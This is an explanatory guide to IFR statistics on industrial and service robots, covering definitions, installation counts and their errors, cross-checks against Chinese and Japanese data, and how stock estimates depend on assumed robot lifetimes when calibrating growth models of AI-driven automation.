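# Robot installation and stock statistics, and how to calibrate growth models with them

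## What robot statistics measure and why growth models need them

Robot statistics are yearly figures for how many robots people buy and how many are in use. Their main source is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a non-profit association founded in 1987 that brings together robot makers, national industry bodies and research institutes. The IFR has over 90 direct members in more than 20 countries, and its stated aims include strengthening the robotics industry and supporting policies that encourage the use of robots. Its Statistical Department, which shares a Frankfurt address with the German engineering association VDMA, has published yearly figures on the world market since 1993.

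The IFR's Statistical Department serves the robotics industry first. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022), in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, examined the IFR database because so many economists were using it to study jobs and productivity. They found that its main purpose is to inform the association's members about their market, and that academic use has always come second. (Jurkat was working in the department by 2025.) Christopher Müller, the department's director, likewise describes the goal as information about the robotics industry for the robotics industry in *World Robotics 2025*, the volume on industrial robots (Müller, 2025). The IFR therefore tracks car and electronics factories, which buy the most robots, in fine detail, with a separate class for makers of car windows, while shops, hotels, hospitals and offices share one leftover class. This doesn't make the totals wrong, but anyone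 modelling the spread of robots through a whole economy has to work with categories drawn around the markets IFR members sell into.

The IFR publishes its figures each autumn as *World Robotics*, in two volumes. The industrial robot volume gives the number of new robots by country, customer industry and task, an estimate of how many are in use, a forecast, and robot density, meaning industrial robots in use per 10,000 employees. The service robot volume reports sales of professional, medical and consumer machines, based on a yearly survey of suppliers. Only the industrial volume comes with a long historical record, a searchable database covering 1993 to 2025, according to the order sheet for IFR's *World Robotics 2026* (2026).

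### What counts as a robot

Both volumes start from the definitions in ISO 8373:2021, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that moves itself, handles objects or positions them. It defines an industrial robot more narrowly, as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more programmable axes, for use in industrial automation.

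"Automatically controlled" means the machine follows a task program, so an arm that a person steers with a joystick does not qualify. "Reprogrammable" means a user can change its motions without altering the hardware. "Multipurpose" means a user can adapt it to a different job, changing the hardware if necessary. An axis is a direction in which the machine can slide or turn, and requiring at least three excludes simple pushers and lifts.

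A service robot is defined much more loosely, as a robot that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. Until 2021 the ISO definition also excluded robots used in industrial automation, and one IFR web page still describes a service robot as one "that does not produce anything". The current standard dropped the exclusion, so a service robot may now work in a factory. The IFR divides service robots by user. Professional robots need a trained operator, while consumer robots, such as vacuum cleaners, do not. Medical robots have had their own category since the 2024 edition.

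A welding arm in a car plant is a typical industrial robot. The IFR also counts wafer handlers, which carry silicon discs between machines in a chip factory. They look more like components of the equipment around them, but they have their own control systems. The IFR excludes handlers that pick and place integrated circuits, along with other devices controlled by the machines they serve.

A wheeled warehouse robot that navigates on its own is a service robot, even on a factory floor, because it usually has no arm and fewer than three axes. If the same vehicle can only follow markers along a fixed path, ISO calls it a "robotic device" and the IFR leaves it out of its logistics figures. If a manufacturer attaches an arm to the wheeled robot, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. An industrial-type arm that mixes drinks in a bar is counted as both an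 industrial robot and a service robot.

Adding the two totals therefore counts some machines twice. Starting with the data for 2024, Müller's department has listed industrial arms used in service and medical work under separate headings, so at least the overlap from bartending and surgical arms is now visible.

A good deal of automation appears in neither volume. The industrial count excludes dedicated machinery, such as loaders that belong to one machine tool, equipment for assembling circuit boards, and automated storage and retrieval systems. Conveyors, lifts and knitting machines fall outside the definition altogether. Jurkat and colleagues advise treating the count as a proxy for automation in general. *World Robotics 2025*, the service robot volume (Müller, Jurkat and colleagues, 2025), excludes military robots, because the IFR promotes the peaceful use of robots, and self-driving passenger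 vehicles, because the IFR regards them as part of the car industry. It generally leaves out drones too, with exceptions mainly for fully autonomous ones.

These omissions are a problem for a model of AI-run machines. Learned software could spread quickly in self-driving taxis and drones, among other places, and a boom in either could leave the IFR's totals almost unchanged. The IFR also counts a small tabletop arm and a machine that lifts car bodies as one robot each, so its figures are a poor measure of how much work a fleet can do.

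### Flow, stock and doubling time

The IFR's two basic quantities for industrial robots are installations and operational stock. Installations are the new robots that users put to work during a year, though many suppliers report shipments instead. They are a flow, like water running into a bath. The operational stock is the number in use at the end of the year, the water in the bath. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

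stock at year-end = stock at the start + installations − withdrawals

Take an invented factory that begins with 100 robots and scraps 3 every year.

| Year | Stock at start | Installed | Withdrawn | Stock at end | Change in installations | Change in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 3 | 109 | – | +9.0% |
| 2 | 109 | 12 | 3 | 118 | 0% | +8.3% |
| 3 | 118 | 9 | 3 | 124 | −25% | +5.1% |

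In the third year the factory buys a quarter fewer robots than the year before, yet its fleet still grows by 5%. Robot sales can therefore fall in the same year that the number of robots reaches a record. The flow reacts quickly to a recession or a burst of investment, while the stock responds slowly because it includes many earlier years of purchases. Anyone who uses a growth rate from the IFR needs to know whether it refers to the flow or the stock.

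The growth rate itself is the new value divided by the old one, minus one. For the first year above that is 109/100 − 1, or 9%. Over several years the average yearly rate *g* comes from the first and last values, *S*₀ and *S*ₙ, and the number of years *n* between them:

*g* = (*S*ₙ / *S*₀)^(1/*n*) − 1

If a quantity keeps growing at the rate *g*, the time *T* it takes to double is

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

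where ln is the natural logarithm. At 9% a year this gives 0.693 / 0.0862, or almost exactly 8 years. (Dividing 70 by the percentage gives 7.8, which is close enough for mental arithmetic.) The case is a real one. In the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, to 5 million.

According to the same release, that stock was more than double its level seven years earlier. Doubling in seven years requires average growth of 10.4% a year, so the stock grew faster than that on average, and growth in 2025 was somewhat slower than the average over the preceding years.

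### Why a growth model needs these figures

Doubling times matter to people who study how advanced AI might affect the economy, because robots could remove a limit on industrial growth. Factories have always needed human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats human labour as the main bottleneck to rapid industrial growth, one that would disappear if AI replaced human guidance and robots replaced human physical labour.

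The paper illustrates the result with a toy example. Suppose that in two years automated factories can build as many new automated factories as already exist, and that three quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 32% a year, and doubles roughly every two and a half years. The numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, but comparing this doubling time with the present industrial stock's eight years gives a sense of how large a break with the past such scenarios involve.

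One proposed route to faster growth is the deployment-data flywheel. Working robots record what they see and do, engineers use the records to train better software, and better robots sell in greater numbers, which produces more records. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) compares this loop to a flywheel because each turn should need less outside effort than the last. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describes a loop in which robots running the control software from one round gather the training data for the next, although people still have to supply the first examples. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues ran a small version of the loop in a library. For two weeks, a robot arm on a wheeled base photographed the shelves while an AI model that interprets images tried to name the books. The team's software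 checked the answers against the library's catalogue, and the researchers retrained the model on the images that passed. Its accuracy on a separate set of shelf photographs rose from 32% to 71.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of scanning, and further data added little.

The library robot is evidence for the part of the loop in which deployment produces data and the data improves software, though it also suggests that the gains can level off early. It can't be used to test the remaining link, from better software to more robots, which depends on customers' decisions to buy. If that link is strong enough to matter for the world economy, its effect should eventually be visible in counts like the IFR's.

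A model of the flywheel needs three things from those counts. The first is a starting stock, because the robots already at work produce the first round of data. The choice of fleet matters a great deal. Industrial robots number 5 million, whereas buyers took only about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to IFR figures reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A fleet of 7,000 has to double nine and a half times to reach 5 million, which would take nearly 24 years even at the toy example's pace. But the larger fleet isn't necessarily the better starting stock, because an arm that repeats the same weld all day may record no useful training data.

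The model also needs a growth rate for a world without the loop. Labour shortages and falling costs have spread robots for decades, and they will still do so after the loop starts. If the stock's growth rose from 9% to 12%, the loop could account for at most three percentage points, and for fewer if a subsidy or a wave of factory building arrived in the same years. A modeller who attributes the whole 12% to the loop will forecast growth that is far too fast.

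Record numbers are poor evidence that the loop has started, because ordinary exponential growth produces them every year. At a steady 9%, a stock of 100 robots gains 9 in its first year and about 18 in its ninth, even with no feedback from data. A self-reinforcing loop should raise the percentage growth rate, so that the stock doubles in eight years, then perhaps in six, then in four. That pattern could also have other causes, and a few good years can look similar.

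We can use robot figures to ask what present growth rates imply if the forces behind them stay the same, and what would have to change in the data before anyone could reasonably conclude that robots had begun to speed up their own spread.

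## Counting factory robot installations and checking the count

The IFR bases all its other figures for industrial robots on its yearly count of installations. It adds up twelve years of installations to estimate the stock, then uses that estimate to calculate robot density. A mistake in the count therefore affects both a model's starting stock and its growth rate.

### From the robot maker to the published table

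Suppose a Japanese company builds a welding robot in the autumn of 2025 and sells it to a system integrator in Germany, a firm that combines robots with conveyors, tools and other equipment into a working production cell. The integrator ships the cell to a car-parts plant in Slovakia and gets it running there in March 2026. Ideally, the IFR would record one welding robot in the Slovak car industry in 2026.

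The maker enters the arm in two questionnaires. According to Jurkat and colleagues, one covers the year's installations by country and task, and the other covers them by country and customer industry. Each has six sheets for different mechanical designs, and the arm goes on the sheet for articulated robots, whose arms have at least three rotary joints. Because every robot should appear once in each questionnaire, the IFR's statisticians can check that the two country totals agree for each design.

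The IFR's constitution requires members to report. Other makers can report voluntarily, and the IFR offers them the results for free. It recommends using the statistics in marketing and in talks with investors, which gives companies a reason to take part but may also encourage them to overstate their figures.

The Japanese company's sales also reach the IFR through the Japanese Robot Association (JARA), one of ten national or regional associations that support the statistics. JARA reports the worldwide shipments of Japanese makers as a combined figure. The IFR uses the associations' data to check the makers' own returns and to fill in for companies that don't report directly. The same welding arm can therefore be reported twice, and the statisticians have to remove one of the two records before they publish.

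The count takes most of a year. In mid-March 2026 the survey for 2025 was still open, according to an IFR call for participants (2026). In June, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary American figure of 38,000 installations, up 11%. By September the figure was almost 38,500, up 12%. The IFR also revises earlier years when it gets new information, so anyone calculating a growth rate should take both years from the same edition.

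### Wrong country, wrong year

The Japanese maker may know only that it sent an arm to Germany in 2025. The IFR accepts shipment data when makers have no installation data, and in that case it counts the arm in the wrong country and the wrong year. For twelve years, Germany's estimated stock will include a robot it doesn't have, and Slovakia's will be one short. The mistake about the country doesn't affect the world total.

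How likely this is depends on how a robot reaches its user. Müller considers shipments a good substitute when a maker sells directly to the user, who is unlikely to store the robot or send it abroad. The robot's task can be harder to find out, because many of these customers do their own programming. Robots sold through integrators are harder to trace. Large integrators often agree a yearly quota and place orders straight into the maker's computer system. If the system doesn't record where a robot will end up, the maker has to ask later, and the integrator may have signed a confidentiality agreement with its customer. Distributors may not know the destination. Countries whose integrators export a lot probably look somewhat more automated in the statistics than they are.

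Errors about the year matter more for a growth model. Shipments and installations are connected by

installations = shipments + robots waiting at the start of the year − robots waiting at the end

Suppose makers ship 100 robots in a year that begins and ends with 10 in warehouses or integrators' workshops. Factories install 100. The next year makers ship 111, but the number waiting rises to 21, so factories again install 100. A count based on shipments would show 11% growth, the IFR's worldwide figure for 2025, although installations had not grown. This is an extreme case, and the error would reverse once the warehouses emptied. But a single year of fast growth in shipments can be partly a build-up of unsold or unused robots.

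The IFR's count also has a permanent gap. Jurkat and colleagues point out that it includes only robots sold on the open market, so it misses any that a company builds for its own factories. This omission may be minor in an ordinary year, but it would be serious in the scenario that most interests growth modellers, where automated factories build the equipment for more automated factories. If the same company owned both sets of factories, the count could miss much of the expansion.

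### Zeros that are not zero

Antitrust law limits what competing robot makers can share, so the IFR publishes a figure only if it is based on at least four non-zero observations, which in practice means at least four companies. It has applied this rule only to data from 2014 onwards.

When a figure for one industry or task fails the test, the IFR usually moves the robots into a vaguer class. Müller gives the example of robots that handle metal castings in a country where only three companies sell them. The table shows a zero for metal casting, and the robots appear under "handling unspecified". If that class still has too few suppliers, the IFR moves them up again, to "unspecified". For small markets, the IFR may withhold the whole breakdown and publish it only for a group of countries, such as Australia and New Zealand.

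A false zero can make growth look much larger than it was. Suppose three companies together sell 60 robots to drug makers in a small country, but the published figure is 0. The next year they sell 60 again and a fourth company sells 5. Sales have grown by 8%, but the published figure rises from 0 to 65.

The rule also means that country figures don't always add up to the regional figure, so a user should take regional and world totals directly from the database. The IFR doesn't apply the rule to its stock estimates. A country's stock can therefore rise in a year for which the database shows no installations, and a stock rebuilt from published installations will be too low.

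Many robots are in the "unspecified" classes because the maker didn't know the customer's industry. Jurkat and colleagues found that, for the average country between 1993 and 2019, 45.2% of the stock had no known industry and 27.7% had no known task. Small markets raise these averages. In western and northern Europe, the shares were 27.9% for industry and 21.2% for task. The shares have fallen sharply everywhere since 2005. Totals by country are much more reliable than totals by industry, especially for the early years.

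### Breaks in the series

The IFR has changed what it counts and how it counts over the years. These are the changes most likely to mislead someone fitting a trend to its data.

| Series | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2000–2001 | Earlier figures include dedicated robots, which belong to one particular machine |
| Australia | 2005 | Earlier figures include New Zealand |
| Countries without a robot association | 2005 | Makers began to report by country, industry and task; earlier figures came from only a few suppliers |
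| United States | 2011 | Earlier figures are for all of North America |
| China | 2013 | The Chinese association began to supply its members' domestic sales |
| Breakdowns by industry and task | 2014 | The four-observation rule took effect |

The break in the US series between 2010 and 2011 is easy to miss because the database repeats the earlier North American figure under "United States". Part of the fall between those two years comes from the removal of Canada and Mexico.

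The break in Japan's data affects installations and stock at different times. Installations from 2001 onward should include only multipurpose robots, but the stock still included older dedicated machines until they reached the end of their assumed lives. Japan had a very large share of the world's robots in those years, so a world trend that starts in the 1990s has the same problem. A model of present growth loses little by starting later, and Jurkat and colleagues think Japanese figures have been more comparable with other countries' since at least 2010.

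### Do Japan's figures balance?

National production and trade figures offer a way to check the count. Leaving imports aside, the robots that a country makes in a year have to go somewhere:

output = installations at home + exports + increase in unsold robots

Japan is an example of how this check works when the sources use the same definition of a robot. *Technical Guide for Export Commodities* (2026), a robot handbook from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), reproduces IFR figures showing that Japan exported 117,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 73.1% of its production. That implies production of about 160,000, with 43,000 left for the home market. The IFR counted 44,000 installations in Japan that year, and imports could easily account for the difference.

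This tests only whether the figures are consistent, because JARA supplies them for both sides of the sum. They would still balance if JARA missed a Japanese maker entirely.

### Why China's output is so much larger

The same test gives a far worse result for China. IFR counted 354,000 installations there in 2025, 59% of the world total, and China accounted for nearly all of that year's worldwide increase. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the robots and foreign suppliers the other 159,000.

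The IFR's source for Chinese makers is also weaker than its sources elsewhere. The China Robot Industry Alliance supplies their sales figures, but it can legally report only on its members. The IFR counts other Chinese makers only if they answer its own survey.

China's National Bureau of Statistics reports in *Industrial Production Operation in December 2025* that the country produced 773,074 industrial robots that year, four times the number the IFR attributes to Chinese makers and more than twice all installations in the country. The bureau surveys only firms with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), so including smaller makers would widen the gap.

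Ownership explains part of the gap. The bureau counts what factories in China produce, including foreign-owned factories, while the IFR separates Chinese from foreign suppliers. If foreign suppliers had built in China every robot they sold there, that would explain 159,000 robots. The true number must be lower, because China still imports many robots. *Monthly Monitoring Report on China's Industrial Robot Trade* (2026), from a laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, puts imports at $1.25 billion for January to November 2025, two thirds of them from Japan.

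Exports explain another part, though the main Chinese reports for 2025 give their value but not their number. Customs recorded just over 25,000 exported industrial robots in April 2026, nearly 90% more than a year earlier, according to Huanqiu's news report *出口量飙升近90%!中国工业机器人,全球爆单!*. That implies about 13,000 in April 2025, or roughly 160,000 for the year at that rate. MOFCOM puts the value of robot exports in 2025 at $1.74 billion, or $1.67 billion without surgical robots, so the average exported machine would have cost about $10,500.

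Unsold robots are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Across Chinese industry, sales in 2025 were 96.4% of the value of output. If robot makers sold the same share, about 28,000 of the robots they made that year went unsold. If makers report shipments, the IFR has already counted the robots held by distributors and integrators, so those robots don't widen the gap.

| China, 2025 | Robots |
|---|---|
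| Official output | 773,000 |
| Installed in China by Chinese suppliers | −195,000 |
| Installed in China by foreign suppliers, if all were made there | −159,000 |
| Exports, rough estimate | −160,000 |
| Unsold, at the average rate for Chinese industry | −28,000 |
| Still unexplained | 231,000 |

Even on these generous assumptions, 30% of the official output is missing from the other sources. One likely reason is a broader definition of an industrial robot. In the Huanqiu report, a customs official in Shenzhen counts self-driving warehouse vehicles as industrial robots, whereas the IFR counts them as service robots or leaves them out. The statistics bureau gives no definition with its output figure, but if it follows the same practice as the official, mobile robots could account for much of the gap. Makers that report to neither the alliance nor the IFR could account for some of it too.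 Double counting is a less likely explanation, because the bureau says it has removed duplicates from the figures of companies that operate in several regions.

### Following the exports abroad

Chinese exports should also appear in the IFR's figures for other countries, so those figures provide another check. The IFR counted roughly 250,000 installations outside China in 2025. If the estimate of 160,000 exports is about right and all of them were industrial robots by the IFR's definition, Chinese factories supplied nearly two thirds of the new robots installed in the rest of the world. That is hard to believe, because Japan alone exported 117,000 the year before, although many of those went to China.

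The mismatch appears in Vietnam, the largest buyer of Chinese robots. MOFCOM's figures imply that China exported about $101 million worth of robots there in 2024. The IFR counted 2,678 installations in Vietnam that year, from makers of every nationality. If all had been Chinese, they would have cost nearly $38,000 each. At the rough average price of $10,500, the exports would be about 9,600 robots. The same calculation for Thailand gives about 7,500 Chinese robots, against 3,723 installations in total.

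Average prices may differ widely between markets, so these estimates could be well off. Still, they differ enough from the IFR's counts to suggest that customs officers classify many machines as industrial robots that the IFR would not. The IFR may also miss some real robots in Southeast Asia, where Chinese makers outside the alliance may be selling to factories that have moved from China.

Trade statistics are also an awkward check because the total depends on which customs codes a compiler includes. The Beijing laboratory adds up nine codes and finds that China exported $248 million more in robots than it imported in the first eleven months of 2025. MOFCOM uses the same nine codes plus one for surgical robots, and reports a surplus of only about $60 million for the full year.

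The list of codes changed again in January 2026, when China introduced separate ones for cleaning robots and for "intelligent bionic" robots, which are modelled on people or animals. A few months later, the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce published *China's robot exports reached nearly CNY20 billion in first five months*. MOFCOM's total for the whole of 2025 was equivalent to about 12.4 billion yuan. The new total includes the bionic class and probably a great many vacuum cleaners, which the old one left out, so someone watching for an explosive expansion of robots could easily mistake the higher figure for the start of one.

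### Growth rates agree better than levels

For a growth model, it is enough that the sources agree on how fast the numbers are changing. The sources for China come fairly close to agreeing on this when compared on the same basis.

The official output totals for different years are not directly comparable. China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to a news report summarised by Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese media. The rise from that figure to 773,074 is 39%, but the bureau's *Statistical Communiqué* (2026) gives growth of 28%. The bureau explains that the group of firms in its survey changes every year, as companies cross the revenue threshold, open or close, and that it calculates growth for a group that is as constant as possible. The 28% is therefore the better guide to growth, and it implies a comparable 2024 figure of about 604,000, which is about 48,000 more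 than the published one.

That is still well above the 15% by which the IFR says Chinese makers' installations at home grew, but exports can account for the difference. The value of exports rose by about half in 2025. Jiemian's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter* quotes a customs figure of 48.7%, and MOFCOM's figure is 52%. Total installations in China rose from 295,000, the figure in the IFR's Chinese-language release for 2024, to 354,000. If the number of exported robots also rose by half, from 107,000 to 160,000, then installations and exports together grew from 402,000 to 514,000, or by 28%, which matches the official growth rate for output.

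The match is exact only by luck, because the export estimate is rough and installations include imported robots. But the result suggests that the official figure is higher mainly because it covers more kinds of machine, and that the additional kinds have been growing at a similar pace. For modelling, the IFR's growth rate for China is more reliable than its level.

North America has a similar pattern. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the region's trade association, recorded orders for about 37,000 robots in 2025, as quoted by MOFCOM. The IFR's figures for the United States, Canada and Mexico total almost 48,000 installations, nearly 30% more. Some difference is expected because A3 reports on North American companies, while the IFR adds Japanese exports and other makers' own reports. Orders also come before deliveries. A3's figure grew by 6.6%, while the IFR's grew by about 9%.

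### Asking the factories

All these checks depend on what makers, exporters or their associations report. Surveys of robot users avoid that dependence, and economists have used good ones in at least three countries.

Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) used the US Census Bureau's Annual Survey of Manufactures, which asks plants about their robots. They found that large plants are much more likely to use robots, and that some areas have far more robots than their industries and employment would predict. In Germany, the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) added robot questions to its yearly panel survey of establishments. *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, by Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, uses the answers for 2014 to 2018 and reports that only 1.55% of plants had a robot in 2018 and that a small group of heavy users owned most of the machines. *Robots and Firms*, by Koch, Manuylov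 and Smolka (2021), follows Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and reports that companies that adopted robots were already performing better than the rest.

These surveys are better for showing who uses robots than for checking a national total. The Spanish survey records whether a company uses robots but not how many, so its results can't be summed to a national count. The German and American surveys do collect numbers, but when a few plants own most of the robots, a national estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes those plants. The surveys also cover robots in use, so they are better suited to checking the IFR's stock figures than its installation figures.

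### How much of the market does the IFR cover?

Müller writes that the data cover "almost the whole population" of industrial robots, citing constant observation of the market and help from national associations. These are good reasons for confidence, but they are not a measurement of coverage. Jurkat and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that the data cover more than 90% of the world market.

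The claim of 90% coverage is believable for Japan, where the figures balance, and for North America, where the IFR counts more robots than the regional association does. The Chinese evidence is too imprecise to confirm the claim. If all 231,000 unexplained machines were industrial robots working in Chinese factories, the world would have installed about 830,000 robots in 2025, and the IFR would have counted only 72% of them. Coverage is likely to be a good deal higher than that, because warehouse vehicles and other machines outside the IFR's definition probably make up much of the 231,000.

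Incomplete coverage does little harm to a growth rate as long as it stays constant. If the IFR always counted 80% of robots, its growth rates would be exactly right. Trouble comes when coverage changes:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × (coverage this year / coverage last year)

If true growth is 5% and coverage improves from 90% to 95%, the published figures will show growth of almost 11%. Something like this could have happened in China. The IFR reports that Chinese makers' share of their home market rose from 47% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. Chinese companies have become more competitive, but part of the ten-point rise could also come from makers that already sold robots and had only just begun to report them.

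### A checklist for users

- Take all years from the latest edition, and take world and regional totals directly instead of adding up countries.
- Start trends after 2010 if possible. For earlier years, replace the American series with a North American one throughout and treat Japan separately.
- Before interpreting a zero, or a sudden rise from zero, look at the "unspecified" classes and the figure for the wider region.
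- Average growth over several years, so that robots waiting in warehouses have less effect.
- Compare Chinese installations with official output by growth rate, using the rate that the statistics bureau publishes.
- Check which customs codes a trade figure includes, especially across the change in January 2026.
- Run the model again with a higher figure for China. If the conclusion changes, the count is not good enough to support it.

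## Estimating how many robots are in use

Even with a perfect count of installations, the IFR wouldn't know how many robots are in use, because factories don't report when they scrap one. Müller writes that observing actual stocks comprehensively is "not feasible" for the foreseeable future. The IFR therefore estimates the operational stock from past installations and an assumption about how long robots last. An error in that assumption can distort the estimate more than errors in the installation count do.

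### The twelve-year rule

For every country except Japan, the IFR assumes that a robot works for exactly 12 years and is then retired, a pattern economists call "one-hoss shay" depreciation. A country's stock at the end of 2025 is therefore the sum of its installations from 2014 to 2025. JARA calculates the stock for Japan, so the world total mixes two methods. Japan had 450,530 robots at the end of 2024, about a tenth of the world total.

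Under the twelve-year rule, the change in the stock depends on only two years of data:

change in stock = this year's installations − installations 12 years ago

This makes the figure for 2025 easy to reproduce. Müller gives the stock at the end of 2024. An IFR chart in Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) gives the number of installations in 2025, and *Robots Grow in Numbers*, an article by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the number for 2013.

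| | Robots |
|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 4,663,773 |
| Installed in 2025 | +603,000 |
| Installed in 2013, withdrawn in 2025 | −178,132 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 5,088,641 |

The result is 9.1% above the previous year's stock, in line with the 9% growth that the IFR reports. The headline figure of 5 million is rounded down, because a stock of exactly 5 million would mean growth of only 7.2%. A model should therefore start from about 5.09 million. The calculation applies the twelve-year rule to Japan too. If JARA withdrew 20,000 more or fewer robots than that rule would, the world total would change by only 0.4%.

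The figures for 2024 pass the same test. The stock grew by 8.9% that year while factories installed 542,076 robots, so about 161,000 must have dropped out of the estimate. That is close to sales in 2012, which were about 159,000, as implied by the 12% rise that ASME reports for 2013.

We can also rebuild the whole 2024 stock from yearly data. Müller charts installations in Asia, Europe and the Americas from 2014 to 2024, which add up to 4.45 million. Adding the robots installed in 2013 brings the total to 4.63 million, less than 1% below the published stock. The two shouldn't match exactly, because the chart leaves out several thousand robots a year and Japan's stock doesn't follow the rule.

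In 2025 the rule produced record stocks in two markets where installations were falling, so neither record is evidence of strong current demand. The Express Tribune's *Industrial robots working in factories surpass 5M worldwide* (2026) reports that installations in Türkiye fell by 9% in 2025, to 3,194, after a record of 4,429 in 2023, while the country's stock rose by 7% to a record 30,990. These figures imply that the IFR removed only about 1,200 Turkish robots from its count, the number that factories there had bought in 2013. In the European Union, installations fell by 11% in 2025, while the stock passed 700,000 for the first time, according to IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026).

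News reports sometimes confuse installations with stock. The Express Tribune reports that China has 59% of the world's active robots, but that figure is China's share of new installations. China's share of the stock was lower, at 43.5% at the end of 2024, because the stock still includes robots from years when China bought a smaller share of new robots.

### How long robots last

The main evidence on the twelve-year rule suggests that 12 years is too short. In 2000, the IFR and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) ran a pilot study among some major robot companies, which pointed to an average service life closer to 15 years. IFR's *World Robotics 2017 Industrial Robots* (2017) therefore described the published stock as a minimum, and said the IFR needed to investigate further before it could recalculate everything. In the 2025 edition, Müller still cites the pilot study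 and keeps the rule "until further notice".

For a time the two organisations published both versions. UNECE estimated that the world stock at the end of 2004 was at least 848,000 robots, assuming a 12-year life, and possibly as many as 1,120,000, assuming a 15-year life. The higher estimate is 32% above the lower one, although the assumed life is only 25% longer. The additional robots date from 1990 to 1992, when sales averaged about 91,000 a year, compared with 71,000 a year over the following twelve years. Much of this difference in sales probably reflects Japan, which had almost half of the world's stock and included simpler machines in its figures.

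Tax write-off periods for robots are much shorter. In Germany, companies normally write off a robot over 5 years in the car industry and 6 years in mechanical engineering, and American tax law also allows 5 years for robotics. But a robot may keep working long after its owner has deducted its full cost. Müller thinks these periods are probably too short as estimates of service life, because owners can refurbish robots.

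The IFR's warning about cheap robots is more serious. Müller expects low-cost models, a recent trend, to last less than 5 years. If he is right, the IFR will keep counting many of them for seven years or more after their owners scrap them.

The IFR's early figures included a large stock of robots in the former Soviet Union, reported around the end of the 1980s. About 80% of the robots in the 1990 figure were simple machines that ran through a fixed sequence. The IFR repeatedly revised the number downwards. It suspected that factories had scrapped many of the robots during the economic upheaval and had never put some of them into operation. From 2007 it no longer counted these robots. The twelve-year rule doesn't account for a collapse like this, so the statisticians had to correct the stock by hand.

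None of this evidence is strong. The pilot study is more than 25 years old and relied on robot manufacturers, which have an incentive to make their products seem durable. A service life of 12 years is a reasonable central assumption for the conventional arms that make up most of the stock, and 15 years is a plausible alternative. It makes sense to assume a much shorter life for cheap models, but the IFR's published totals don't show how many there are.

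### Depreciation instead of a fixed life

Economists usually assume that capital equipment wears out gradually. The perpetual inventory method applies this idea to robots by subtracting a fixed share of the old stock every year and adding the new installations:

*R*ₜ = (1 − *d*) × *R*ₜ₋₁ + *I*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the stock at the end of year *t*, *I*ₜ is the year's installations and *d* is the depreciation rate. With a rate of 5%, the stock of 4.66 million robots at the end of 2024 shrinks to 4.43 million during 2025, and new installations raise it to 5.03 million.

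Jurkat and colleagues report that economists including Graetz and Michaels have taken the IFR's first stock figure as given and used this method for all later years, with rates of 5, 10 or 15%. When Jurkat's team did the same for the world, the 5% rate gave the estimate closest to the IFR's own stock.

Depreciation can also mean a loss of value or usefulness rather than scrapping. In most economic models, a machine that has lost 10% counts as nine tenths of a machine. A stock calculated with a 10% depreciation rate may therefore measure productive capacity, while the IFR's stock counts robots. But capacity also depends on the quality of new machines. Jurkat and colleagues point out that the IFR treats a robot from 2019 as equal to one from 1993, and that a quality-adjusted measure would grow faster if the technology has improved.

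The twelve-year rule has a depreciation rate hidden inside it, and solving the equation for *d* reveals it:

*d*ₜ = 1 − (*R*ₜ − *I*ₜ) / *R*ₜ₋₁

Jurkat and colleagues found that between 1993 and 2019 the IFR withdrew an average of about 7% of the old stock each year for the world and 4% for individual countries. The country average is probably lower because many countries had only recently begun to buy robots, so they had few that were 12 years old. The world rate ranged from 4.6% to 9.8% in single years.

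For 2025 the same calculation gives 178,132 / 4,663,773, or 3.8%, which is below that range. The IFR still removes every robot from its count after 12 years, but the robots from 2013 are now a small part of a much larger stock, so the lower rate doesn't mean that robots have become more durable. A modeller reproducing the IFR's recent figures should use a depreciation rate of about 4%, since the historical world average of 7% would make the stock grow too slowly.

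### The stock under steady growth

A simple formula shows how much the choice of service life matters. Suppose installations now run at *I* robots a year and have always grown at a continuous rate *g*, which is ln(1 + yearly growth). Then *a* years ago they ran at *I*e^(−*ga*). If every robot works for *L* years, the stock is the sum of all installations from now back to *L* years ago:

stock = ∫₀ᴸ *I*e^(−*ga*) d*a* = *I*(1 − e^(−*gL*)) / *g*

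If robots instead disappear at a continuous rate *d*, a share e^(−*da*) of those installed *a* years ago is still in use. The sum now has no cut-off:

stock = ∫₀^∞ *I*e^(−(*g*+*d*)*a*) d*a* = *I* / (*g* + *d*)

The IFR chart in Popa's article shows installations rising from 254,000 in 2015 to 603,000 in 2025. That is average growth of 9.0% a year, or *g* = 0.0865. With *I* = 603,000, the formulas give these results:

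| Assumption | Stock | Compared with a 12-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Life of 5 years | 2.45 million | −46% |
| Life of 12 years | 4.50 million | – |
| Life of 15 years | 5.07 million | +13% |
| Depreciation of 5% | 4.42 million | −2% |
| Depreciation of 10% | 3.23 million | −28% |
| Depreciation of 15% | 2.55 million | −43% |

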